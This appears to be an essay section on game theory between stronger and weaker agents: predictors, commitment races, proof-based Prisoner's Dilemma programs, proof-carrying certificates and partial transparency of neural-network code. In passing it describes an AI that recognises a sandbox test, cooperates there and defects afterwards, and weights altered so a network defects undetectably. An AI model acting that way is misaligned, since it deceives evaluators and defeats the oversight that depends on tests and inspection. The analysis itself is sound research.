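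Few readers could list a billion billion sequences, so software usually uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. Budinich and Fortnow show that players can safely use fewer random bits this way only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptography depends on such functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) prove in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that if they don't, a reader can exploit a player short of random bits in any repeated zero-sum game that calls for random play. The reader reconstructs the hidden seed from the moves it sees, then plays the best response.

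A weaker agent can protect itself against a reader of any ability by using fresh random bits. Pseudorandom bits work only against readers that cannot reverse the generator. Neither helps if the reader can see the seed or the draw itself, for example because the agent disclosed its memory along with its code.

A more basic problem is that agents built on language models are bad at choosing at random. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, they picked the letter with the higher probability almost every time. When they had a tool that supplied random numbers, the frequencies of their choices were within about 1 to 3 percentage points of the stated probabilities on average.

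The models did not always use the tool when they had to choose their own strategy. In a version of matching pennies, Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of decisions when the payoffs were symmetrical, but in only 7 per cent when one prize was larger. Foster estimates that an opponent who knew the models' habits could earn 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Such an opponent had no clear gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, whose choices with the tool came closest to the equilibrium odds. When the right probabilities are known, Foster recommends giving the model both the probabilities and the tool.

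Passwords written by language models have the same weakness in practice. *Vibe Password Generation*, a report from the security company Irregular, describes 50 separate requests to Claude Opus 4.6 for a password. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. Popular strength checkers still rated a typical one as excellent. Coding agents can call a secure generator, but some did so when asked to "generate" a password and not when asked to "suggest" one.

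If Bob chose his password this way, Alice would still leave the account alone in the joint project, because her 36 per cent chance of guessing it is far below the 92 per cent she needs. If she could keep guessing without being punished, she would soon have his money.

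## Games in which the weaker agent gains from being predicted

Bob had to turn down the joint project because Alice could predict him. But in other games, an agent does better against a perfect predictor than against someone who cannot predict it at all. Vladimir Slepnev described one such game in 2011, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) retells it.

A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The AI can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't understand how the AI works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor.

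The human reasons that the AI will foresee any number the human picks and choose its best response. So the human writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

| Human writes | AI's best response | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | $3 | $7 |
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | any number | $10 or nothing | nothing |

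The human stops at 9 because, if the human wrote 10, the AI would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

Without prediction, any two numbers that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium, so the rules alone don't favour either player. Prediction gives the advantage to the player who is easier to predict. Both players write their numbers at the same time, but the AI's number depends on the human's, so the human in effect moves first. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post about the game, remarks that the result would be the same if one player showed its number and left the room before the other chose.

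Another commenter objects that the human also predicts the AI perfectly, since the AI does write 1. That is true, but the human only needs to know that the AI foresees the human's number and best responds to it, while the AI has to simulate the human.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect either. The post shrinks the game to numbers from 0 to 3, where the real choice is between 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns a certain $1. Writing 2 earns $2 if the AI foresees it, and nothing if the AI expects a 1 and writes 2 itself. Writing 2 is therefore better on average if the AI predicts correctly more than half the time. In the full game, suppose the AI writes 5 when it fails to foresee the 9. Writing 9 is then better on average than a safe 5 if the AI predicts correctly more than five times in nine.

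### Agent Simulates Predictor

The number game is a variant of Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem that Gary Drescher posed. Drescher's problem builds on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a clear box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

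Kovařík and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem resembles their trust game with simulation. The predictor is in the position of Alice, the player who decides whether to trust the other. It fills the box if it trusts the agent, and the agent defects by taking both boxes.

In Drescher's version, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, so it knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the agent takes both in either case. The predictor doesn't have enough computing power to simulate the agent, but it can follow this argument, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

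An agent that could not simulate the predictor might have taken only one box, reasoning that the million goes to agents that do. Whether the ability to simulate the predictor costs an agent money depends on how it would otherwise have reasoned. Many decision theorists think an agent should take both boxes even when it can't see inside, because its choice cannot change what is already there. An agent that follows their advice gets $1,000 with or without the simulation.

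### A policy instead of a best response

In both problems the stronger agent does badly because it treats what it foresees as settled and picks the best response to it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an alternative in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to everything it might observe. The agent picks the policy with the best overall results and follows it even when another action looks better at the time.

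In Newcomb's problem, the agent could adopt the rule "take one box whatever I foresee", which earns the million if the predictor can work out the rule. In the number game, the AI could adopt the rule "write 5 whatever I foresee". If the human knows this rule, their best response is also to write 5, and the AI gets $5 instead of $1. A commenter on the forum post suggests that the AI could do even better by rewriting itself to always write 9.

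But the human in Slepnev's game knew only that the AI was a good predictor. If it can't read the new rule, it still writes 9. With the human's payoff first:

| AI's rule | Human can read the rule | Human cannot read it and writes 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best respond to the human's number | $9, $1 | $9, $1 |
| Always write 5 | $5, $5 | 0, 0 |
| Always write 9 | $1, $9 | 0, 0 |

If the human reads and believes the rule with probability *q*, always writing 5 earns the AI an average of 5*q* dollars, compared with $1 for giving in. The rule is therefore worth adopting if *q* is above 20 per cent, or above 11 per cent for the greedier rule.

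The AI can also reduce what it loses when the human cannot read the rule. Suppose it gives in 55 per cent of the time when it foresees a 9 and otherwise writes 5, with similar odds for 6, 7 and 8. A human who writes 9 then averages $4.95, slightly less than the $5 available for writing 5, so a human who can read the rule writes 5. If the human can't read it and still writes 9, the AI averages 55 cents instead of nothing. This softer rule is worth adopting if the human has at least about a 10 per cent chance of reading it.

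All these rules help only if the weaker agent can read them, so they are of little use deep inside a program it can't analyse. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post by Abram Demski, suggests how to build an agent whose policy a weaker one can still predict. The agent first reasons briefly and chooses a policy based on what it believes at that point. It then reasons for much longer, but only to carry out the policy.

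A predictor with too little computing power to run the whole agent may still be able to run its short first stage. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent chooses its policy in this stage, before it knows what is in the opaque box. It chooses to take one box because agents with that policy do better. The predictor can predict this choice, so it fills the box. If the predictor needs only 95 per cent confidence to do so, the agent can choose a policy of taking one box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time, much as Bob did with his robot.

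It is hard to decide how long the first stage should last. If it is too short, the agent chooses a policy using crude beliefs, and if it is too long, the agent already knows what is in the box and wants to take both boxes. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose the length. When an agent deals with many weaker agents, a first stage short enough for one of them to simulate may be too long for another.

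### Commitment races

The stronger agent wants to fix its policy, and the weaker agent its number, before learning the other's choice. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*.

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten others whenever they expect the threat to work, and they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control one that commits later.

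An agent comes second here if it has already learned about the other's commitment when it makes its own, regardless of which commitment is earlier in time. This is a problem for a good predictor, because it can come second to a commitment that the other agent has not made yet.

If neither agent learns about the other in time, they may make commitments that clash. Without prediction, the number game has an equilibrium in which each player writes 9 with probability 8/9 and 1 otherwise. The numbers then add up to more than 10 about 79 per cent of the time, and each player averages $1. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war.

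Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has an incentive to commit early. Kokotajlo thinks AIs may be more prone to this problem than humans, partly because an AI can make a drastic commitment just by altering its code. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

One objection is that agents with better foresight make better commitments. A commitment that an agent cannot undo will hurt it badly if it has misjudged the situation, and a stronger agent will misjudge it less often. On this view, the race to commit depends more on knowledge than on speed, and stronger agents will usually win it.

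The number game shows that this isn't always true, because the human wins while knowing almost nothing about the AI. But the human does know the exact payoffs. Suppose the AI could earn $2 by walking away, and the human didn't know this. If the human wrote 9, the AI would turn down the remaining $1, and the human would get nothing. A human who knew about the $2 would have written 7 and got $7. An agent that knows less about the other side can more easily ignore its threats, but has more trouble choosing a demand that the other side will accept. In most real bargaining, where the payoffs aren't known exactly, the second effect seems likely to matter more.

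*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now defends only a weaker claim, that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

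### When inability works as a commitment

A weaker agent may not need to win a race, because the lack of an ability can commit it just as firmly. Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, gives an example in which two players each decide whether to factor a large number. With the first player's payoff first:

| | Second player factors | Second player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First player factors | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
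| First player doesn't | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Each player would like the other to factor the number. Suppose the first player has an ordinary computer that can't factor it, while the second has a quantum computer that can do so without effort. The second player knows the first won't factor the number, so it has to do the work itself to avoid losing 10. The first player gets 3 and the second gets 1.

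If the first player also gets a quantum computer, this outcome is still an equilibrium, but there are now two others, and the first player averages only 1 in both. In one the first player does all the work, and in the other both players randomise. Seeman concludes that the first player would refuse the computer even if it were free.

The same thing happens in Seeman's example of two students who share credit for ten questions. The stronger student can answer all ten with little effort, but for the weaker one the last three take more effort than they are worth. In the only equilibrium, the stronger student answers everything and the weaker one does nothing. If the weaker student became just as able, there would also be an equilibrium in which that student did all the work.

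Seeman argues that this is why people sometimes pretend to be less able than they are. An agent that discloses its code to a stronger reader would find it harder to pretend, since the reader might discover the agent's real ability.

The commenters on the forum post argue about whether stupidity explains the weaker agent's gain. One points out that a rock resting on the accelerator would win at Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Another replies that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose. A third cites Thomas Schelling's point that visibly eliminating some of one's own options is often an advantage. Schelling's point seems to explain the factoring game best, because the first player still wants the money but the second can see that the first has no way to do the work.

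### A simple program against an unbounded player

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study this advantage, which they call "the tyranny of the weak", in games that two players repeat indefinitely. One player has unlimited memory and computing power. The other has to use a finite automaton, a program with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton's current state determines its action, and its opponent's action determines its next state.

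The automaton must also be connected, meaning that the other player can move it from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. It can punish the other player, but the other player can always return it to the state it was in before the punishment.

Gilboa and Samet show that the unbounded player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton the weaker player might choose. Roughly, the unbounded player experiments until it can predict the automaton, then plays the best response forever. The experiments may lower its payoffs while they last, but they don't affect its average payoff over infinitely many rounds.

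This would not work if the automaton could punish forever. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one program might always cooperate, while another cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. The best response is to defect in every round against the first program and never against the second. A player who doesn't know which program it faces can find out only by defecting, which would ruin its chances against the second. If the automaton is connected, the player can always repair the damage.

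The weaker player can exploit the unbounded player's dominant strategy. It knows that the unbounded player will end up playing the best response to whatever automaton it meets, so it picks an automaton to which the best response is good for the weaker player. Gilboa and Samet compare this to blackmail.

A program with four states is enough to do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

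| State | Program's action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 4 |

As long as the other player cooperates, the program cycles through the first three states and defects in one round out of three. If the other player defects, the program moves to state 4 and defects until the other player has cooperated once and received nothing for it.

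| Unbounded player's behaviour | Its average | Program's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Defects only in state 3 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Defects only in state 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unbounded player cooperates in every round, even though the program defects in every third, because no other strategy would earn it more than 1.33 per round. The program averages 2.33, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. A more elaborate program could average close to 2.5, but no more, because the unbounded player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting.

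If the weaker agent disclosed this program, the stronger agent could read the four rules and skip the experiments. The weaker agent would then no longer need to make its punishment reversible, since a stronger agent that already knows about a permanent punishment won't trigger it by accident.

The unbounded player would do better if it could commit to a policy of its own, such as cooperating only with programs that never defect against it. As in the number game, this works only if the weaker player learns of the policy before it chooses a program.

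### Why this fails in zero-sum games

Gilboa and Samet find the opposite in zero-sum games, where the unbounded player can drive the long-run average payoff of any finite automaton, connected or not, down to the automaton's guaranteed payoff.

In the two-number guessing game, for example, the unbounded player can number all possible automata. In each round it finds the lowest-numbered automaton that fits every move so far and plays the best response to that automaton's next move. Each wrong prediction rules out at least one candidate. Only finitely many candidates come before the real automaton, so the unbounded player makes a finite number of mistakes and then wins every round.

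The four-state program could exploit its opponent because both players did better when the opponent gave in than when they both defected. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another, so the automaton can't make a response more attractive to the opponent without lowering its own payoff by the same amount.

The stronger player doesn't need unlimited computing power for this, but it does need to be far more capable than the weaker one. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) shows that to beat every automaton with *n* states in all but a limited number of rounds, a single automaton needs at least about 2ⁿ states, though not vastly more. Beating every 20-state automaton therefore takes at least about a million states, and each state the weaker player adds roughly doubles this minimum.

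Seeman proves a related result for games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. If a change to such a game raises one player's payoff in every outcome, such as a smaller penalty for computation, that player can't end up worse off in equilibrium. A player in these games therefore never has a reason to refuse a better computer.

### Code written to be read

Even when there are gains to share, a weaker agent benefits from being predicted only if it chose its code with the predictor in mind. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that did not do this and loses a great deal. The agent trades on the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that, once deployed, will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. He deploys it only if he is quite sure that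 the agent will pay.

If the agent simply picks the best action once the virus is out, it pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the code, so he deploys the virus. If the code makes the agent refuse whatever happens, he never deploys it and the agent loses nothing. The fixed refusal makes the researcher respond to the agent, just as the human who wrote 9 made the other player respond. An agent whose developers never considered that someone like the researcher might read its code is more likely to be the one that responds.

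It also matters when the agent fixes its policy. In another version of the example, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code, but the agent can still modify itself before he decides whether to deploy the virus. An agent that considers only what its actions cause will see no point in changing, because the change can't affect the copy. Soares and Fallenstein would prefer an agent that recognizes that the copy would face the same choice and reach the same conclusion. If such an agent decides to make itself refuse, the researcher will predict this from the copy. A weaker agent that can't rely on this reasoning should fix its policy before it discloses anything.

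The stronger agent also has to respond to what it reads. In the number game, it would do better if it refused to read the human's code and so couldn't predict the human, as long as the human knew this. The human would then have no reason to expect a 1 in reply to its 9. But a weak agent can't easily check that a strong one hasn't read its code, and if it assumes the strong one has, it will still write 9.

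## Programs that search for proofs with unequal budgets

A weaker agent can also base its action on what it can prove about the stronger one. Critch and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma program that does this, called DupocBot(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and the proof can be at most *k* symbols long, where *k* is its proof budget. If it finds a proof, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects.

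DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as *k* is large enough for a proof that the program cooperates. It defects against a program that always defects, whatever the budget, because a sound proof system has no proofs of false statements.

### How two DupocBots cooperate

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that both searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect.

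The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. For any statement P, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Here, P is "both DupocBots cooperate". If P has a short enough proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will then cooperate itself, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both programs cooperate.

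This can feel like a trick. Critch and colleagues break the underlying argument into four steps, roughly as follows:

1. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate." Logic allows such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a proof. By combining S with the fact that S has a proof, the programs can also prove that they both cooperate.
3. A proof that they both cooperate makes them cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S states, so this reasoning has proved S.
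4. S therefore has a proof, and it follows from S that both programs cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev, who also devised the number game, first proved this for programs that can search proofs of any length. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) built a wider theory on his result. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch proved a version for limited searches in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The length of the proof that the programs need grows much more slowly than *k*, so the proof fits within the limit once *k* is large enough.

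Critch proves that two programs of this kind cooperate whenever both budgets are above some threshold, however far apart the budgets are. For this to hold, each program must add an allowance to its budget that grows with the length of the other's code, because a proof about a program has to specify that program, including its budget. A very long program may make the proof much longer, but a huge budget adds little, since even 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 binary digits to write.

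Nobody has calculated the threshold. Levine lists calculating it as an open problem, along with how fast it grows as the programs get longer. Duclaux and colleagues have checked the equal-budget case in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, but their method also shows only that a threshold exists.

### When one budget is too short

Suppose the stronger agent submits a DupocBot with an ample budget, and the weaker agent submits one with a budget of ten symbols. No proof about the other program fits into ten symbols, so the weaker program defects. The stronger program can't find a proof that the weaker one cooperates, because that is false, so it defects too. With the payoffs used so far, each agent gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

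A bigger budget for the stronger program would not help, because a false statement has no proof of any length. If the weaker program's budget rose past the threshold, each agent would gain 1, so the stronger agent should be willing to give up almost that much for the increase.

The weaker agent's budget can also be too small because the stronger agent's code is too long or tangled. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot doesn't reward opponents made of "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse. If such an opponent always cooperates, DupocBot still defects and gets 3, while the opponent gets nothing. Here the weaker agent's limits hurt only the stronger agent, which would have done better with more readable code.

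### Why no opponent can exploit DupocBot

DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, and a sound system proves only true statements. So DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, however able the opponent is. A stronger opponent can write code that DupocBot cannot analyze, but DupocBot then defects. At any budget, even zero, DupocBot is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1.

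A proof is about what the program does in the real game, so the program can't mislead the other agent by recognising a test. Alice had no such protection when she simulated Bobble's AI, because an AI that recognised the sandbox could cooperate there and defect afterwards. The proof is still worthless if the stronger agent runs different code from the code it disclosed, or can make an undetectable deviation, which is a change in behaviour that doesn't affect anything the weaker agent observes.

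A program can cooperate without proving that the other is certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other program cooperates with at least that probability. With large budgets and *q* set at 95 per cent, two copies both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

### Cooperating by default

CupodBot(*k*), or "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's default. It is the program that cooperated with a constant defector when its limit was ten characters. It never exploits another program, since it defects only after proving that the other program defects. Two CupodBots with large equal budgets both defect, even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot. The argument from Löb's theorem also works with the two actions swapped, so both programs find a proof that both will defect.

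Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, so that DupocBot would get 3 and CupodBot nothing. They couldn't prove it, but in November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues proved that it holds whenever the two programs have equal budgets, and checked the proof in Lean.

Duclaux and colleagues' proof uses symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. Their proof system treats the two actions alike, so the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because no opponent can exploit DupocBot. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action.

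CupodBot tries to prove that DupocBot defects. This is true, but CupodBot still loses. Its proof would have to establish that DupocBot's search fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that proving a search fails can take more symbols than that search was allowed.

A larger budget makes such proofs possible, so the result can change when the budgets are very unequal. Duclaux and colleagues always give both programs the same budget, but the extreme case follows from their definitions. Suppose again that the weaker program has a budget of ten symbols. In their system a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so the weaker program can't prove anything about the other program. It therefore always takes its default action, and a stronger program with an ample budget can prove this.

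| Weaker program (10 symbols) | Stronger program (ample budget) | Weaker gets | Stronger gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, so it defects | DupocBot defects | 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot, so it defects | CupodBot defects | 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot, so it defects | Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| CupodBot, so it cooperates | DupocBot cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot, so it cooperates | CupodBot cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot, so it cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 3 |

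The weaker CupodBot now does well against DupocBot, which exploited it when their budgets were equal. But the stronger agent chooses which program to submit, and if it knows that the weaker program will cooperate regardless, its best response is to submit one that defects.

When its search for a proof fails, a weaker agent should therefore defect or, in other games, take the action that secures its guaranteed payoff. This default matters more to a weaker agent because its searches fail more often.

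There is an exception if most of the stronger programs the weaker agent meets would cooperate with an agent that always cooperates. Suppose the weaker agent can prove nothing, and a share *p* of the stronger programs would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, while the rest would defect. If all of them would defect against an agent that always defects, cooperating by default earns 2*p* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if *p* is above one half. The weaker agent would need good evidence that *p* is this high, since each program that cooperates with it gets a payoff of 2 when it could get 3 by defecting.

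An agent whose search fails may still have some idea of what the other program will do. Levine suggests logical induction, which assigns something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. But an agent that cooperates based on such a probability gives up DupocBot's guarantee.

### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

Some programs that cooperate with DupocBot defect against an agent that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against an agent that always defects. An agent that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets a payoff of 3. A CupodBot with a budget of ten symbols fails the second test for the same reason.

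Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a person who has a cold and must decide whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could have mutated and put the person in hospital, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behavior and choose its mutations accordingly.

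PrudentBot does not distinguish between a weak AI agent acting for a person and a virus, although the two are not much alike. It tests only whether the other program's cooperation depends on how others treat it. A weaker agent can get such a program to cooperate only if the program can prove that the agent would defect against a defector.

If proofs can be of any length, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a budget, and the outcome of both pairings is unknown when the budgets are large and equal. PrudentBot has to show that DupocBot defects against a defector, which requires proving that DupocBot's search fails. Both programs cooperate if that proof fits into the shared budget and defect if it doesn't. Barasz and colleagues avoid the problem by using a stronger proof system for this test, with an added axiom that the first system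 is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program with a budget can't do this and can only use a larger budget. A stronger agent is therefore better able to run PrudentBot than a weaker one.

Stronger axioms can also create a capability gap. Barasz and colleagues describe WaitFairBot, a family of cooperative programs whose cooperation takes progressively stronger axioms to prove. Any program in their framework that defects against a program that always defects will fail to reach mutual cooperation with later members of the family, even if its proofs can be any length.

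### Letting the stronger agent write the proof

A weaker agent doesn't have to find the proof itself. The simplest version of Critch and colleagues' DupocBot goes through every string of symbols in alphabetical order, checking whether each is a valid proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, but checking any one of them takes almost no time. Critch and colleagues remark that two DupocBots would cooperate within a fraction of a second if they happened to try the right proof first.

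The stronger agent can therefore search for a proof and send it to the weaker agent as a certificate, which the weaker agent only has to check. The weaker agent doesn't need to trust the sender, because an invalid proof fails the check and the weaker agent defects as before. The weaker agent still needs a budget large enough to read the whole proof.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied this idea to ordinary software. The consumer, a computer that receives a program from an untrusted producer, first publishes a safety policy that sets out what the program may do. Both sides use the policy and the code to compute a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the code is safe. The producer proves the statement and attaches the proof to the code. Once the consumer has checked the proof, it can run the code any number of times without further checks. The consumer has to trust only its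 own policy and a simple proof checker. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe.

In Necula's main example, the code adds up a list of numbers. The proof shows that the code reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns an integer. Proving this about a loop requires an invariant, a fact that remains true every time the loop repeats, and the producer supplies the invariant along with the code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, by Necula and Lee, had earlier applied the method to programs that run inside the core of an operating system, where a mistake can do a lot of damage.

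Duclaux and colleagues' own project shows how much easier checking can be than proving. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its 159,000 lines of Lean. Lean's checker, a far simpler program, verified every theorem, so nobody had to trust the agents. A sceptical reader would still have to study the ten definitions that all the results depend on.

### What a certificate can cover

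A certificate can cover any property that someone can state exactly and prove from the code. An agent could certify that its program never contacts an address outside a fixed list. It could also certify that the program has no access to a source of randomness, which Bob needed to show in the trust game. A short decision program could come with a proof that it will cooperate with a particular DupocBot.

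"Bargains in good faith" is too vague to prove, so someone would first have to turn it into a precise condition. The weaker agent would then have to make sure it is the right one. Levine gives the example of a tool that returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A stronger agent could do the same on purpose.

Critch and colleagues misjudged a program that they had set as an easy exercise for readers. The program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They answered that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everybody if its budget is large enough. A proof of the condition would make the program defect, which would make "if I cooperate" false and the condition automatically true. Because a proof of the condition would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that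 such a proof exists.

Neural networks are much harder to certify. A trained network is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds billions of stored numbers. It is feasible to prove that this program stays within its own memory, but the proof doesn't show what the network will decide, because that depends on the stored numbers. Training doesn't produce anything like Necula's invariants to explain those numbers. Levine notes that even the engineers who design these systems often cannot follow a model's thinking except by reading the text it writes while it reasons.

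Running a deterministic network on one input proves what it outputs for that input. But this takes the weaker agent as much computation as a simulation, and a bargaining agent may receive any of an enormous number of messages, each of which would need its own run. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on how networks work internally will identify features that other agents can reason about.

A stronger agent built on a neural network could still offer a useful certificate if the network doesn't make the final decision. For example, the network could negotiate while a short conventional program controls the payment and releases it only when the goods arrive. The certificate would then have to cover only the short program.

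## Disclosed code whose behaviour the weaker agent cannot check

Suppose the stronger agent offers no certificate but hands over its full code, including a large neural network that makes its decisions. The weaker agent can't tell from the billions of numbers in the code whether the network will cooperate. If the stronger agent had altered some of those numbers to make the network defect, the weaker agent would not notice.

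Duclaux and colleagues call this kind of limited view partial transparency. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief gives a probability for each program the other player may have submitted. If the program can see everything, the belief always puts 100 per cent on the other player's actual program. If it can see nothing, the belief is the same whatever the other player submits.

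### Changes that the other player cannot see

A player has undetectable deviations if it can make its program take any action without changing the other player's belief. More exactly, for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive, and every action, there is a second program that looks the same to the other player and takes that action when it receives that belief.

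An agent with the full text of two files can always see whether they differ. But if it can't tell which of them would defect, it has no more reason to treat them differently than an agent that sees no difference.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same outcomes as the ordinary game, as long as nobody randomises. The other program can base its action only on its belief, so a change that doesn't affect the belief can't affect the action. Each player can therefore switch to its best response without provoking a reaction, so a pair of programs is stable only if both actions are best responses. Every equilibrium of the ordinary game is also an equilibrium of the program game, because the players can submit programs that always take the equilibrium actions.

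Suppose two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and each player gets 2. If one player substitutes a defector that looks the same, the other program still cooperates, and the player who switched gets 3. The other player can do this too, so the only stable outcome is mutual defection, which gives each player 1.

DupocBot also loses its protection. Its version for partial transparency searches for a proof that each program on its list will cooperate, then cooperates if the programs with proofs have a high enough combined probability. If it requires 90 per cent and assigns 95 per cent to programs with proofs, it will cooperate even when the real opponent is a defector that leads it to the same belief.

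The theorem's condition is strict, because every program must have a lookalike that behaves differently. The theorem no longer applies if the weaker agent can recognise just one program with certainty. If that program is CliqueBot, for example, the weaker agent can submit CliqueBot too, and the two will cooperate. The weaker agent doesn't need to understand any other program the stronger agent might have submitted.

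### When only the stronger agent can deviate unseen

The main example in Duclaux and colleagues' paper gives both players the same view of each other, so it doesn't cover a capability gap. But they define undetectable deviations separately for each player, and the one-sided case follows from that definition.

Suppose the stronger agent reads the weaker one's program perfectly, while the weaker agent can't detect any change in the stronger one's. The stronger agent can always switch to its best response unnoticed, so the weaker agent must expect a best response to whatever its own code does. The weaker agent can't make hidden changes, because the stronger agent would see them and respond. Only the weaker agent can therefore make a credible commitment.

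The table applies this to three games from earlier sections, assuming that reading costs nothing. It shows the best stable outcome without randomising.

| Game | Neither agent can read the other | Only the stronger agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 each | 1 each |
| Bobble's trust game, stronger agent could steal | 0 each | 0 each |
| Bobble's trust game, weaker agent could steal | 0 each | $25,000 each |
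| Conitzer's Up and Down game, weaker agent picks the row | 1 each | weaker 2, stronger 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stronger agent would defect no matter what code it read, so the weaker agent has to defect too. As before, the deal in the trust game goes ahead only if the agent whose code is read is the one who could steal.

All the gains in the table come from the weaker agent's disclosure. The weaker agent can't check the stronger agent's code, so disclosing that code achieves no more than a promise would. A weaker agent that trusted the code anyway would do even worse, and would get nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The stronger agent loses too, because in the second row it gets $25,000 less than it could have if the weaker agent had been able to read its code.

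### Hidden behaviour that no efficient inspector can find

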